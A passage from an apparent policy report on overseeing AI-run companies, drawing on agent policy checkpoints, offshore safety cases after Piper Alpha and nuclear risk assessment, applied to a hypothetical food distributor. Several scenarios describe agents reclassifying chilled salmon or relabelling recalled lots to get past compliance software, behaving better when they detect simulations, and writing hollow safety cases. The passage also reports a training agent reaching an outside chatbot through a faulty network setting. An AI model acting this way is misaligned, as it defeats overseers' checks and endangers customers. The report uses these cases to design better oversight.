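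Yu and colleagues used another program to find such rules and repair or discard them. With the remaining rules in place, the share of the agent's changes to bookings and orders that broke policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. The airline's policy requires customers to confirm changes. If it is read as allowing one confirmation to cover a batch of changes, the airline's starting figure is 36.8 percent instead of 66.3.

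A program can test whether a rule is workable, but not whether it is the right rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026) says that its own fixed rules always give the same result for the same input but may not be correct or complete. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that policies rarely define the concepts they depend on, such as which information is sensitive. A food safety rule can similarly depend on what counts as "chilled".

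### Keeping chilled food below 5°C

Suppose the law requires the food distributor to reject chilled goods warmer than 5°C. A probe in each crate reports the temperature, and software checks each of the day's 50,000 orders before it can leave. If the probes work, the 500 warm orders stay in the warehouse.

But the managing agent has also set a target for reducing waste, and 500 rejected orders a day make it hard to meet. The agent in charge of the product catalog notices that the software never stops goods listed as "not chilled", so it moves smoked salmon and cream cakes into that category. The software still checks every order and reports full compliance, while warm salmon goes out to restaurants. An agent could also miscategorize goods without trying to get around the rule, for example if a supplier's description was ambiguous.

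A regulator can make such reclassification harder. The checkpoint that Yu and colleagues built relies only on what customers say and what other software reports, never on an agent's own claims. Similarly, a regulator could require the distributor to take each product's category from an official list. The prototype from Joshi and colleagues can apply a rule to a whole class of things, so a rule for fish would cover smoked salmon without naming it. The prototype also blocks anything that no rule permits, so a new product would stay in the warehouse until it was classified. Whoever classified it would need to know about food and could not be an agent with a waste target.

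Human inspectors could still help by opening boxes to check the contents against the catalog, instead of taking temperatures. This would also be sampling, but much more effective, because a catalog entry applies to every box of the same product. Finding one box of salmon that the catalog lists as "not chilled" could expose thousands of bad orders.

### When every agent complies and the company doesn't

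Even if the rules for each agent have no loopholes, they may not produce the result the regulator wants from the company. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the AI lab of the bank Santander, simulates this problem in lending.

The simulation has 200 automated lending components and two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has short credit histories, so the estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain: the uncertainty is 0.65 for this group and 0.30 for the other. Each component marks applicants down for uncertainty. Leaving out random error, the formula is:

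score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Each component approves any applicant whose score reaches its threshold. The rule requires each component to treat applicants with the same score alike, and every component always obeys it.

Caution starts at about 0.3, which takes 0.09 off the score of an applicant with a long credit history and about 0.20 off the score of one with a short history. Over 400 steps, the components become more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses, which hurts applicants with short histories more. Across 20 runs, the average gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points without any breach of the rule.

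In a second version, software monitored the two groups' approval rates. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the software reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction that grew with the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

The 41-point gap comes from a simulation and does not predict what would happen at a real bank. The components are simple formulas rather than AI models, and the simulation is set up to make them more cautious over time. The software that limits the gap can also measure it directly, whereas a bank would have to work with delayed and unreliable data. The rule is weak because it lets a lender penalize uncertainty by any amount, as long as it does so consistently. A cap on caution would have kept the gap smaller, but a regulator would have had to know in advance that caution was the problem.

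Still, the simulation shows that a company can break a rule about its overall results while all its parts follow their own rules, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues don't claim more than that. The second version succeeded with a limit on the result for the whole population, which is a performance-based rule.

### Starting with principles

If regulators don't yet know which specific rules to set, they could start with broad principles and add detail later. Schuett and colleagues recommend this for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. At first, the law might require only that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level, though it could be specific where requirements are already clear, such as what information to report. Regulators and independent bodies would supervise developers closely, perhaps with some officials based permanently in the developers'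 offices. The requirements would become more specific as good practices emerged and regulators gained expertise.

The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules might be better if any of them is wrong. Several also hold for AI-run organizations. These organizations' risks are poorly understood and changing, safety practices are new, firms' incentives differ from the public interest, and regulators lack expertise and information. It is less clear that regulators could judge such a firm's practices more easily than they could write detailed rules for it, because people can't follow much of what the firm does.

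The two remaining assumptions don't hold for a firm like the food distributor. Frontier developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, so they are well placed to invent better practices, and they are rich enough to cope with a vague law. The distributor has one owner and rents its models. The argument for starting with principles is therefore much stronger for frontier developers than for companies that run on their agents.

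So far, governments have done more to set principles for agents than to turn them into fixed rules. According to Joshi and colleagues, US banking regulators left AI agents out of their revised guidance on model risk in April 2026 but still held banks responsible for governing them. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun an initiative on standards for agents. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, requires firms to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" but does not specify how. The EU has moved faster toward fixed rules in one respect, by listing banned practices in its AI Act.

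In non-binding guidance, cybersecurity agencies in the United States and allied countries recommend checking an AI agent's actions against policy each time it uses a tool, rather than only when it starts up. A regulator could turn this into a prescriptive rule fairly easily, because an inspector can see whether a firm has these checks in place. Determining whether the checks apply the right rules would be much harder.

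## What did safety cases achieve offshore after Piper Alpha?

Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, in June 1988 and missed several obvious faults. The platform used written permits to stop one crew's work from endangering another's. On July 6 the permit system failed, and 167 people died. Britain then replaced much of its prescriptive regulation of offshore safety with goal-setting rules, under which each operator must make a safety case for its platform. AI developers have since borrowed the idea of a safety case.

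### What went wrong on the platform

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, had to infer the cause because most of the equipment had sunk and key witnesses had died. According to a summary of his findings in the *Oil & Gas Journal* (Vielvoye, 1990), a pump for condensate (a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas) stopped working during the night shift. The crew tried to start a second pump, which was out of service for maintenance. They didn't know its pressure safety valve was missing, and the metal plate in the valve's place leaked.

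The first explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room, and the firefighting water supply failed soon afterwards. Larger explosions followed. Many men stayed in the accommodation block, where nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out. Only 61 survived, most by climbing down ropes and hoses or jumping into the sea.

The permit system should have warned the night shift about the valve. All permits came from one central point on the platform so that jobs would not conflict, but the crew that removed the valve failed to communicate this at the shift handover. Cullen found that this was not an isolated mistake. Managers at Occidental, which ran the platform, had assumed that the permit system was working because nobody reported problems with it. The owner of the food distributor would make the managers' mistake by treating a daily summary that reported no problems as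 proof that 400 agents were coordinating well.

Occidental also kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control while divers were working, despite a recommendation to end this practice. Even with the pumps running, mineral scale would have blocked many of the nozzles that were supposed to spray water on the fire. The company had long known about the scale but had not finished replacing the pipes.

Cullen was just as critical of the Department of Energy, whose inspectors checked a sample of each platform's equipment and practices. He called their visits "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The department had too few inspectors and gave them poor guidance, but Cullen doubted that this type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety. For example, an inspector can check that a permit form exists without learning whether workers on the night shift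 read it.

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. Operators would have to prepare safety cases and keep them up to date. Most new regulations would set objectives, because he thought the old ones imposed outdated solutions and encouraged companies to put compliance ahead of safety. But he also recommended some prescriptive rules, including lifeboat places for 150 percent of the people on board and permit procedures that require closed valves to be physically locked and tagged.

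### How the British regime works

The Safety Case Regulations came into force in May 1993. They require a separate safety case for each installation, whether a fixed platform or a mobile drilling rig. The operator must show that it has adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that it has reduced the risks of major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation in British waters unless HSE has accepted its safety case.

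HSE's assessors read each case and sent the operator written notes about its weaknesses. By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes about problems that the operator had to fix before HSE would accept the case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample of notes, almost 45 percent were about engineering, 40 percent about hazard analysis and 15 percent about management systems. Some operators installed new equipment as a result, and others improved the fire protection of their escape routes.

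Other regulations set the goals that the safety case has to address. The fire and explosion regulations of 1995, for example, require operators to protect people from fire and prepare for emergencies, but mostly let them choose how. Since 1996, operators have also had to list the parts of an installation whose failure could cause a major accident, and those meant to prevent or limit one. An independent, competent person then checks that those parts are suitable and in good condition. The operator chooses and pays this verifier, who may work for the same company if they are far enough removed from the managers whose work they check.

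The law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, in which the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. An employer may decline a precaution only by proving that this burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a precaution is still compulsory if the burden is only slightly greater than the benefit.

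Operators usually start from established good practice, and sometimes use a calculation to decide whether they need to go further. In its simplest form, they must adopt a precaution unless

C > F × V × N

Here C is the cost of the precaution, N is the number of deaths it would be expected to prevent over its lifetime, V is the value placed on preventing one death, and F is the number of times the cost must exceed the benefit to be "grossly" disproportionate. Suppose fireproofing an escape route would prevent 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years, so N is 0.2. If V is £1 million and F is 6, the operator must do the work if it costs up to £1.2 million. This limit is less precise than it looks, because N depends on estimates of how often fires start and how many people would be in the way.

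### Did it make platforms safer?

Most of the early evidence comes from the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE was judging its own regime, although it hired Aberdeen University researchers to survey managers and workers and estimate costs.

Thirteen installations had safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. The improvements would cut their combined expected deaths from four a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70 percent. However, three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction, so the typical installation improved much less. These figures are also estimates from the companies' own safety cases, not counts of actual deaths, and a company that wants HSE to accept its case has a reason to make the "after" figure look good.

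Operators spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on the regime up to the end of 1995, close to the bottom of HSE's forecast range. That was about half of their total spending in response to Piper Alpha and the inquiry. Over 15 years, HSE expected benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion and costs of £1.6 billion to £2.4 billion, so even its lowest estimate of the benefits exceeded its highest estimate of the costs. In 1995, though, companies could quantify only a small part of the benefits.

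Managers mostly supported the regime. Many said it had made them think about risk more systematically, and 15 of the 16 oil companies in the survey said it had improved their operations abroad. Managers also complained about paperwork, and one had to write separate safety cases for installations with identical designs. Owners of drilling rigs doubted that a regime designed after a fire on a large production platform suited their work. Many companies hired contractors to calculate their risks because they lacked the expertise. This undermines the idea that firms learn about their own dangers by writing safety cases.

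Of the 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 percent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks, and fewer than 1 percent felt less confident. But more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, and nearly one in four thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence of the documents' quality.

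The later record is mixed. HSE's offshore statistics for 2009/10 showed no deaths in the activities it regulated for the third year in a row, but 17 people died in related activities outside its remit, 16 of them in a helicopter crash. Major and significant leaks of oil and gas rose from 61 to 85 in a year, and major injuries rose from 30 to 50. Leaks matter because Piper Alpha began with one, and because they are frequent enough to reveal changes in safety that deaths from rare disasters cannot. The increase shows that accepted safety cases had not brought leaks under control, though a single bad year doesn't show that the regime was failing.

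Offshore safety cases are usually compared with regulation in the United States, which before 2010 relied more on prescriptive rules and checklists. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. The national commission that investigated the disaster reported in 2011 that the death rate per hour worked offshore from 2004 to 2009 was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the difference to culture and regulation, and recommended that the United States adopt elements of the safety case.

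This comparison can't isolate the effect of safety cases. "European waters" includes Norway, which also sets goals for operators but has its own system and much stronger unions. The Gulf had thousands of installations, many of them small, and a different mix of jobs. After the 2010 disaster, the United States required operators to run safety management programs, but did not make them wait for a regulator to accept a safety case. A later fall in American deaths would therefore not show what safety cases do, and the shock of the disaster could have caused it.

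The before-and-after comparison for Britain has the same problem, because operators began moving emergency shutdown valves and changing platform designs soon after Piper Alpha, years before they had to submit safety cases. When the Aberdeen researchers asked 21 companies what had changed their safety management, nine mentioned the regulations, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. One respondent called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence". But the Health and Safety Executive pointed out that operators may have made some of the earlier changes in anticipation of the regulations, so leaving them out would understate the regime's effect.

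The absence of another disaster like Piper Alpha does not settle whether safety cases prevented deaths. If safety had not improved and Britain could expect one such disaster every 25 years on average, it would have about a 22 percent chance of going 38 years without one. There is fairly good evidence that safety cases led companies to find and fix particular hazards, but much weaker evidence that they prevented a particular number of deaths.

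### Paper safety

The sociologist Charles Woolfson was among the regime's main critics. In *Paying for the Piper* (1996), Woolfson, John Foster and Matthias Beck argued that goal-setting regulation gave oil companies too much discretion over their own safety, while workers remained too weak to challenge them. They also distrusted the industry's injury figures. A contractor's employee who feared that the operator would not have them back had good reason not to report an accident, so the injury rate could fall because workers had become more afraid to report injuries.

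Supporters can reply that the old rules hadn't limited companies' discretion much in practice, since inspectors missed obvious faults on Piper Alpha. HSE can also refuse to accept a safety case, which gives it more power over a company than an occasional fine would. But neither reply answers the point about workers, because an assessor in an office depends on people offshore to say when the written procedures don't match what happens at night. In the 1995 survey, 19 percent of safety representatives didn't know that management had to consult them on the safety case.

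The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refueling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the plane's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work anyway. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

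Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He recommended shorter documents, written by the people who operate the equipment, and a new name, "risk cases", to discourage the assumption that a system is safe. The Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026). They use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made. To remedy this, they recommend starting the safety case when design begins, so that it can influence the design, and revising it until the system goes out of use.

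AI makes paper safety much cheaper to produce. BAE Systems had to pay engineers to write the Nimrod documents, but the food distributor's agents could produce a 500-page safety case overnight, with every hazard classified and every section in the right format. A regulator could learn almost nothing from its length and polish. As in the news experiment by Shen and colleagues, the agents could promise one thing in the documents and do another.

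### Safety cases for AI

Researchers began proposing safety cases for the most capable AI models in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop and deploy. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on someone else's model, so its proposal would not cover the food distributor. The UK's AI Security Institute began researching safety cases the same year, and its researchers published outlines of what one might contain. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

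Feakins and colleagues, safety engineering researchers at the University of York, think that much of this work uses the name "safety case" without the method. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests confirm only part of that. The early AI safety cases mostly tried to show, once a model was finished, that testers had not found anything too dangerous, which is a much weaker argument, particularly if the tests miss something. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended staff access to the model and wrote new tests based on those failures.

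In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behavior, making it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

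OpenAI's guidelines include some protections against paper safety that had no equivalent for the Nimrod. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) on a Chinese financial news site, reports that someone from another team must look for holes in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If a problem emerges that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause all the affected training.

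OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, makes safety cases part of a wider process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that the safeguards differ at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Staff need the model to reach real code and internal messages, so at that stage OpenAI relies on the model's own good behavior, automatic filters and monitoring instead of isolation.

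An incident on September 20 shows why a safety case has to cover the whole chain of events. An agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. In that time, the food distributor would ship about 5,200 orders. A safety case that covered only the speed of the monitoring would have missed this delay, which was the slowest step. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though a person or program still has to give the order.

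The biggest difference from the offshore regime is who accepts the safety case. HSE accepts the case for an oil platform, and operating without its acceptance is a crime. At OpenAI, the company's own leadership decides, supervised by a board committee. Outsiders have some access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that examine its models and safeguards from the inside. They resemble the independent verifiers offshore, but they are not backed by a regulator that can refuse a safety case.

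Britain, which invented the offshore regime, has no equivalent for AI either. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the country had no legal framework for the safety of frontier AI. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The gaps the committee listed included safety evidence before release, independent verification of developers' claims and a power to stop deployment. HSE has had offshore equivalents of all three since the 1990s.

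### A safety case for the food distributor

Suppose a supplier finds listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in one lot of smoked salmon (a batch that a factory made and labeled together) and recalls it at 2 a.m. The food distributor has 300 packages from that lot in its warehouse and another 80 on trucks. Part of the distributor's safety case argues that no recalled lot reaches a customer.

The claim should cover only packages that the distributor still holds when the recall notice arrives, so that someone can test it. The distributor can't stop a delivery it made yesterday, and warning customers who already have the salmon would need a separate argument. The table shows what would have to be true for the claim to hold, and who could check it.

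| Supporting claim | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The company receives every recall notice | Its log, next to the food authority's public list | A person |
| The agents identify the right lots from each notice | Their answers for 200 past notices | A person |
| The records give the right lot for each package | Labels on a random sample of boxes | A person |
| The release software stops every lot on the recall list | The program's code, and surprise drills | A person who can program |
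| Drivers don't deliver recalled goods already on their trucks | Surprise drills with a harmless product | A person |
| No agent gets around the block, for example by giving old stock a new lot number | The full record of the agents' actions and messages | Only another AI |
| The agents still handle recalls properly after a change of model | Thousands of simulated recalls, graded for unusual behavior | Only another AI |

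Most of this would be familiar to a food inspector. People can read labels, time a drill and see whether the salmon comes back. The last two claims are different because they rest on more evidence than people can read. They also matter most if agents have a reason to keep stock moving. An agent with a target for reducing waste might move the salmon into a new lot during repacking. The release software would then let it through, and the company's log would show a successful recall.

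Drills help less than they seem to. To be 95 percent confident that a recall fails less than 1 percent of the time, the owner would need about 300 drills in a row without a failure, assuming conditions stay the same. At one drill a day that would take ten months, and the supplier would probably have updated the models by then. Another AI could run 300 simulations in an afternoon, but the agents might recognize them as simulations and behave better than usual. According to Bu, OpenAI tells developers in its training guidelines to watch for this.

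The owner could still test the AI that reads the records by hiring someone to hide 50 fake relabelings in old records and count how many the AI found. If it found 48, the regulator would have a useful estimate of how often it catches that kind of cheating, but not of how often it catches methods nobody had thought to plant. AI reviewers made serious errors in METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, so a high score on a simple test might not predict how well the AI would do in a real recall.

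Keeping the case current would also be harder than it is offshore. Cullen wanted operators to update a safety case regularly and after any significant change. A platform's steel and pipes don't change between modifications, but the distributor's managing agent could rewrite the other agents' instructions several times a day. If every rewrite counted as a significant change, the regulator could never finish assessing the case, but if none did, the company could soon be operating very differently from how the accepted case describes it.

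The better option would be to redesign the company so that it depends less on evidence that people can't check. The factory could print each package's lot number in a code that the agents can't change. Handheld scanners could check the code against the food authority's recall list at the loading dock and again at the customer's door, and would not record a delivery if the lot was on the list. The agents would have no access to the scanners' software, and the contractors who drive the trucks would be paid only for scanned deliveries. An agent could still give the salmon a new lot number in the company's records, but that would no longer get it to a customer. An inspector could test this with one recalled package and a scanner.

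## Can risk be calculated as it is for nuclear plants?

A safety case can argue that an accident is unlikely without saying how unlikely. Operators of American nuclear plants calculate a figure, such as one badly damaged reactor core in 30,000 years of operation. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, combines the failure rates of individual parts with the ways those failures can together cause an accident. If it also worked for AI-run organizations, a regulator could limit their risk without following their decisions.

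### From fixed designs to calculated risk

The oldest American reactor rules, known as Part 50, date from 1956. The approach that grew up around them was deterministic, meaning that it assessed safety without considering how probable an event was (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, 2024). A designer had to show that the reactor would survive a fixed list of accidents, such as the sudden break of its largest cooling pipe, even if a piece of safety equipment failed at the same time.

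Designers allowed for what they didn't know by leaving safety margins, for example by making a pipe stronger than the worst expected pressure required. They also relied on defense in depth, or several layers of protection in case one fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts four layers: a plant built so that accidents rarely start, equipment that protects the core if one does, a containment building that holds in radioactive material, and siting and evacuation plans that protect people if it escapes.

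This approach gave no way to tell which accidents mattered most. In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of the techniques behind modern risk assessment. The study suggested that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more dangerous than the giant pipe break that designers had focused on. A review group then found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operators' mistakes, the kind of failures the study had emphasized, melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

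In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely, as a complement to the deterministic approach and defense in depth. "Risk-informed" refers to this combination. A plant can't drop a layer of protection based only on a calculation that it rarely matters.

### How the calculation works

Suppose a plant has two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps if the grid fails. The figures are invented, and a real assessment combines thousands of such sequences.

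The analyst starts with an initiating event, in this case a loss of grid power, which happens about once every 25 years (0.04 times a year). An event tree maps the possible outcomes, branching wherever a safeguard works or fails. If both generators are unavailable, batteries run essential equipment for a few hours, and the crew has that long to restore power before the core overheats.

The analyst calculates the chance that both generators are unavailable using a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose each generator fails 2 percent of the times it is needed and is out for maintenance 1 percent of the year, and the plant never services both at once. The chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The chance that either one is out for maintenance while the other fails is 2 × 0.01 × 0.02, which is also 0.0004. The total is about 0.0008.

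| Step in the accident | Chance | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | – | 0.04 a year |
| Neither generator is available | 0.0008 | 32 per million years |
| The crew fails to restore power in time | 0.05 | 1.6 per million years |

Analysts add up the frequencies of every accident sequence that ends in a damaged core to get the plant's core damage frequency, which might be 30 per million years. They also calculate how often an accident would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could be protected. The NRC uses these two figures as stand-ins for the risks of death from cancer and from immediate radiation injury, respectively. Under its safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the comparable risks that people already face.

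### Asking to change a plant

The plant's operator now wants to do longer repairs while the reactor is running, which would put each generator out of service for 3 percent of the year instead of 1 percent. The chance that neither generator is available would roughly double, to 0.0016, and this sequence would damage the core 3.2 times per million years instead of 1.6.

The NRC judges such requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174. The 2018 revision, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), gives these guidelines:

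| Increase in core damage frequency | Response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 per million years | The NRC considers the request, usually without needing the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 per million years | The NRC considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 per million years |
| More than 10 per million years | The NRC does not normally consider it |

The figures for large early releases are ten times lower. The generator request would add 1.6 per million years to a total of about 30, so the NRC would consider it.

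That is only one of five tests. The change must also comply with existing rules (unless the plant is asking for an exemption), preserve defense in depth, leave enough safety margin, and come with a plan to monitor the results. The NRC calls its numerical boundaries indicative and examines requests near them more closely. It also tracks the combined effect of successive changes, which makes it harder for a plant to split one large increase in risk into several small ones.

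The NRC keeps the older protections partly because they can work against unforeseen failures, which no calculation includes. It also prefers built-in equipment to procedures that people have to remember. For the food distributor, that would favor a scanner at the loading dock over an instruction to agents not to ship recalled goods.

### Monitoring plants with colors

The risk calculation is accurate only if the equipment is as reliable as the calculation assumes. Under the Maintenance Rule, which the NRC adopted in 1991 and began enforcing in 1996, a plant must set reliability goals for its important equipment, track the results and correct the problem if it misses a goal. Before taking equipment out of service, it must also assess how much doing so adds to the risk. The plant in the example would have to consider carefully whether to dismantle a generator during a storm that could bring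 down the grid.

Since 2000, the Reactor Oversight Process has turned each plant's record into colors. For example, an indicator of unplanned shutdowns is green up to three per 7,000 hours of operation, white above three, yellow above six and red above 25. Inspectors' findings also get a color, based on how much the problem increased the core damage frequency:

| Color | Increase per million years |
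|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 |
| White | 1 to 10 |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 |
| Red | More than 100 |

Worse color ratings bring more inspections and can eventually lead the NRC to shut the plant down. An AI-run company could easily produce similar indicators, but its own agents would be producing the data. Nuclear plants also report their own indicators, which is partly why the NRC stations inspectors there.

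### Did the new approach make plants safer?

American reactors produced about 66 percent of their maximum output in 1990, 88 percent in 2000 and more than 90 percent in most recent years, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But most of this improvement came before the color system began. The industry had also set up its own institute after Three Mile Island to inspect and compare plants.

Changes in ownership also explain part of the improvement. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked deregulation of electricity markets and mergers between plant owners to a 10 percent improvement in operating performance. They compared plants with the same safety regulator, so the NRC's rules can't easily explain the difference.

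A plant can run steadily without being safe. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes nuclear regulation as a mix of performance-based and management-based rules, and uses it to illustrate how hard it is to measure safety outcomes. There is good evidence that plants improved under the risk-informed approach, but not that the approach caused the improvement.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to disaster. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspected the plant less because it considered the owner a good performer. The NRC had also let the plant delay a shutdown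 for inspection, relying on its guidance for license changes and a risk estimate that was too low. Even that estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepted, so a more accurate one might not have changed the decision.

### Fukushima and the missing scenarios

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded it. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of about 6 meters. The water disabled nearly all the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment at once, and three reactors melted down.

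Critics of probabilistic risk assessment argue that it covers only the scenarios somebody includes, and that multiplying the failure rates of separate generators is useless if one wave can flood them all. They also argue that the calculated frequencies look optimistic compared with experience. By 2011, five power reactors worldwide had suffered major meltdowns in about 14,500 years of combined operation. That is about 345 per million years, more than three times the 100 per million in the NRC's guidelines.

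Defenders reply that this comparison groups very different reactors together. Chernobyl's design would not have received a license in the United States, and the three meltdowns at Fukushima had a single cause. They also argue that Fukushima shows what happens when a company doesn't assess its risks properly. TEPCO's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 meters, and an assessment that accounted for such a wave would have drawn attention to the generators in the basements. American assessments had already identified a total loss of power as a major danger, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988.

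Both sides have a point. The NRC's response drew on the older approach by ordering plants to keep portable pumps and generators, which help in a total loss of power whether or not anyone predicted the cause.

### The rules are changing again

The United States is now giving these calculations a bigger role. Part 53, a new set of reactor rules, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Developers can choose it instead of the older rules, which were built around reactors cooled by ordinary water (NRC, 2026). Risk assessment is central to Part 53 but mostly plays a supporting role under the older rules, and Part 53 applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. An NRC official expects approvals within 18 months and application costs to fall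 by half or more, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

The NRC is also rewriting the rest of its rules under an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. In July, Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the largest proposal is 553 pages long. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let plants replace prescriptive requirements with risk-informed or performance-based ones. It would also let them use calculated risk to show that a change is too minor to need the NRC's approval.

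By early September the NRC had proposed nearly all the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. In late October it finalized the first major change to reactor rules under the order, letting developers reuse safety evidence from government demonstration reactors, gHale reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026). In November it announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new or especially important issues. The agency said this preserves independent review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

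It is too early to know how these changes will affect safety. But the NRC had half a century of practice with risk calculations before it put them at the center of a licensing route, and a regulator of AI-run companies would start with almost none.

### Two checkers that fail together

The generator example left out common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Both generators might have the same faulty part or contaminated fuel. If 5 percent of each generator's failures also disabled the other, the chance of a shared failure would be 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001, which is more than the 0.0008 from all other causes combined.

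The food distributor would have the same problem with AI checkers. Suppose two of them compare every package with the list of recalled lots, and either can stop a delivery. Each misses 1 recalled lot in 100. A simple way to allow for shared failures, the beta-factor model, gives

P(both miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Here p is the chance that one checker misses a recalled lot, and β is the share of those misses whose cause affects both checkers. In the table, we assume that the company handles 500 recalled lots a year.

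| Shared failures (β) | Both checkers miss | A recalled lot gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | Every 20 years |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 925 | Every 22 months |
| 50 percent | About 1 in 200 | Every 5 months |
| All | 1 in 100 | Every 10 weeks |

Adding a third checker would not help much. If all three shared 10 percent of their failures, they would still miss about 1 lot in 1,000. Keeping two checkers and halving the shared failures to 5 percent would cut the miss rate to about 1 in 1,700. The company should therefore make its checkers less alike before it buys more.

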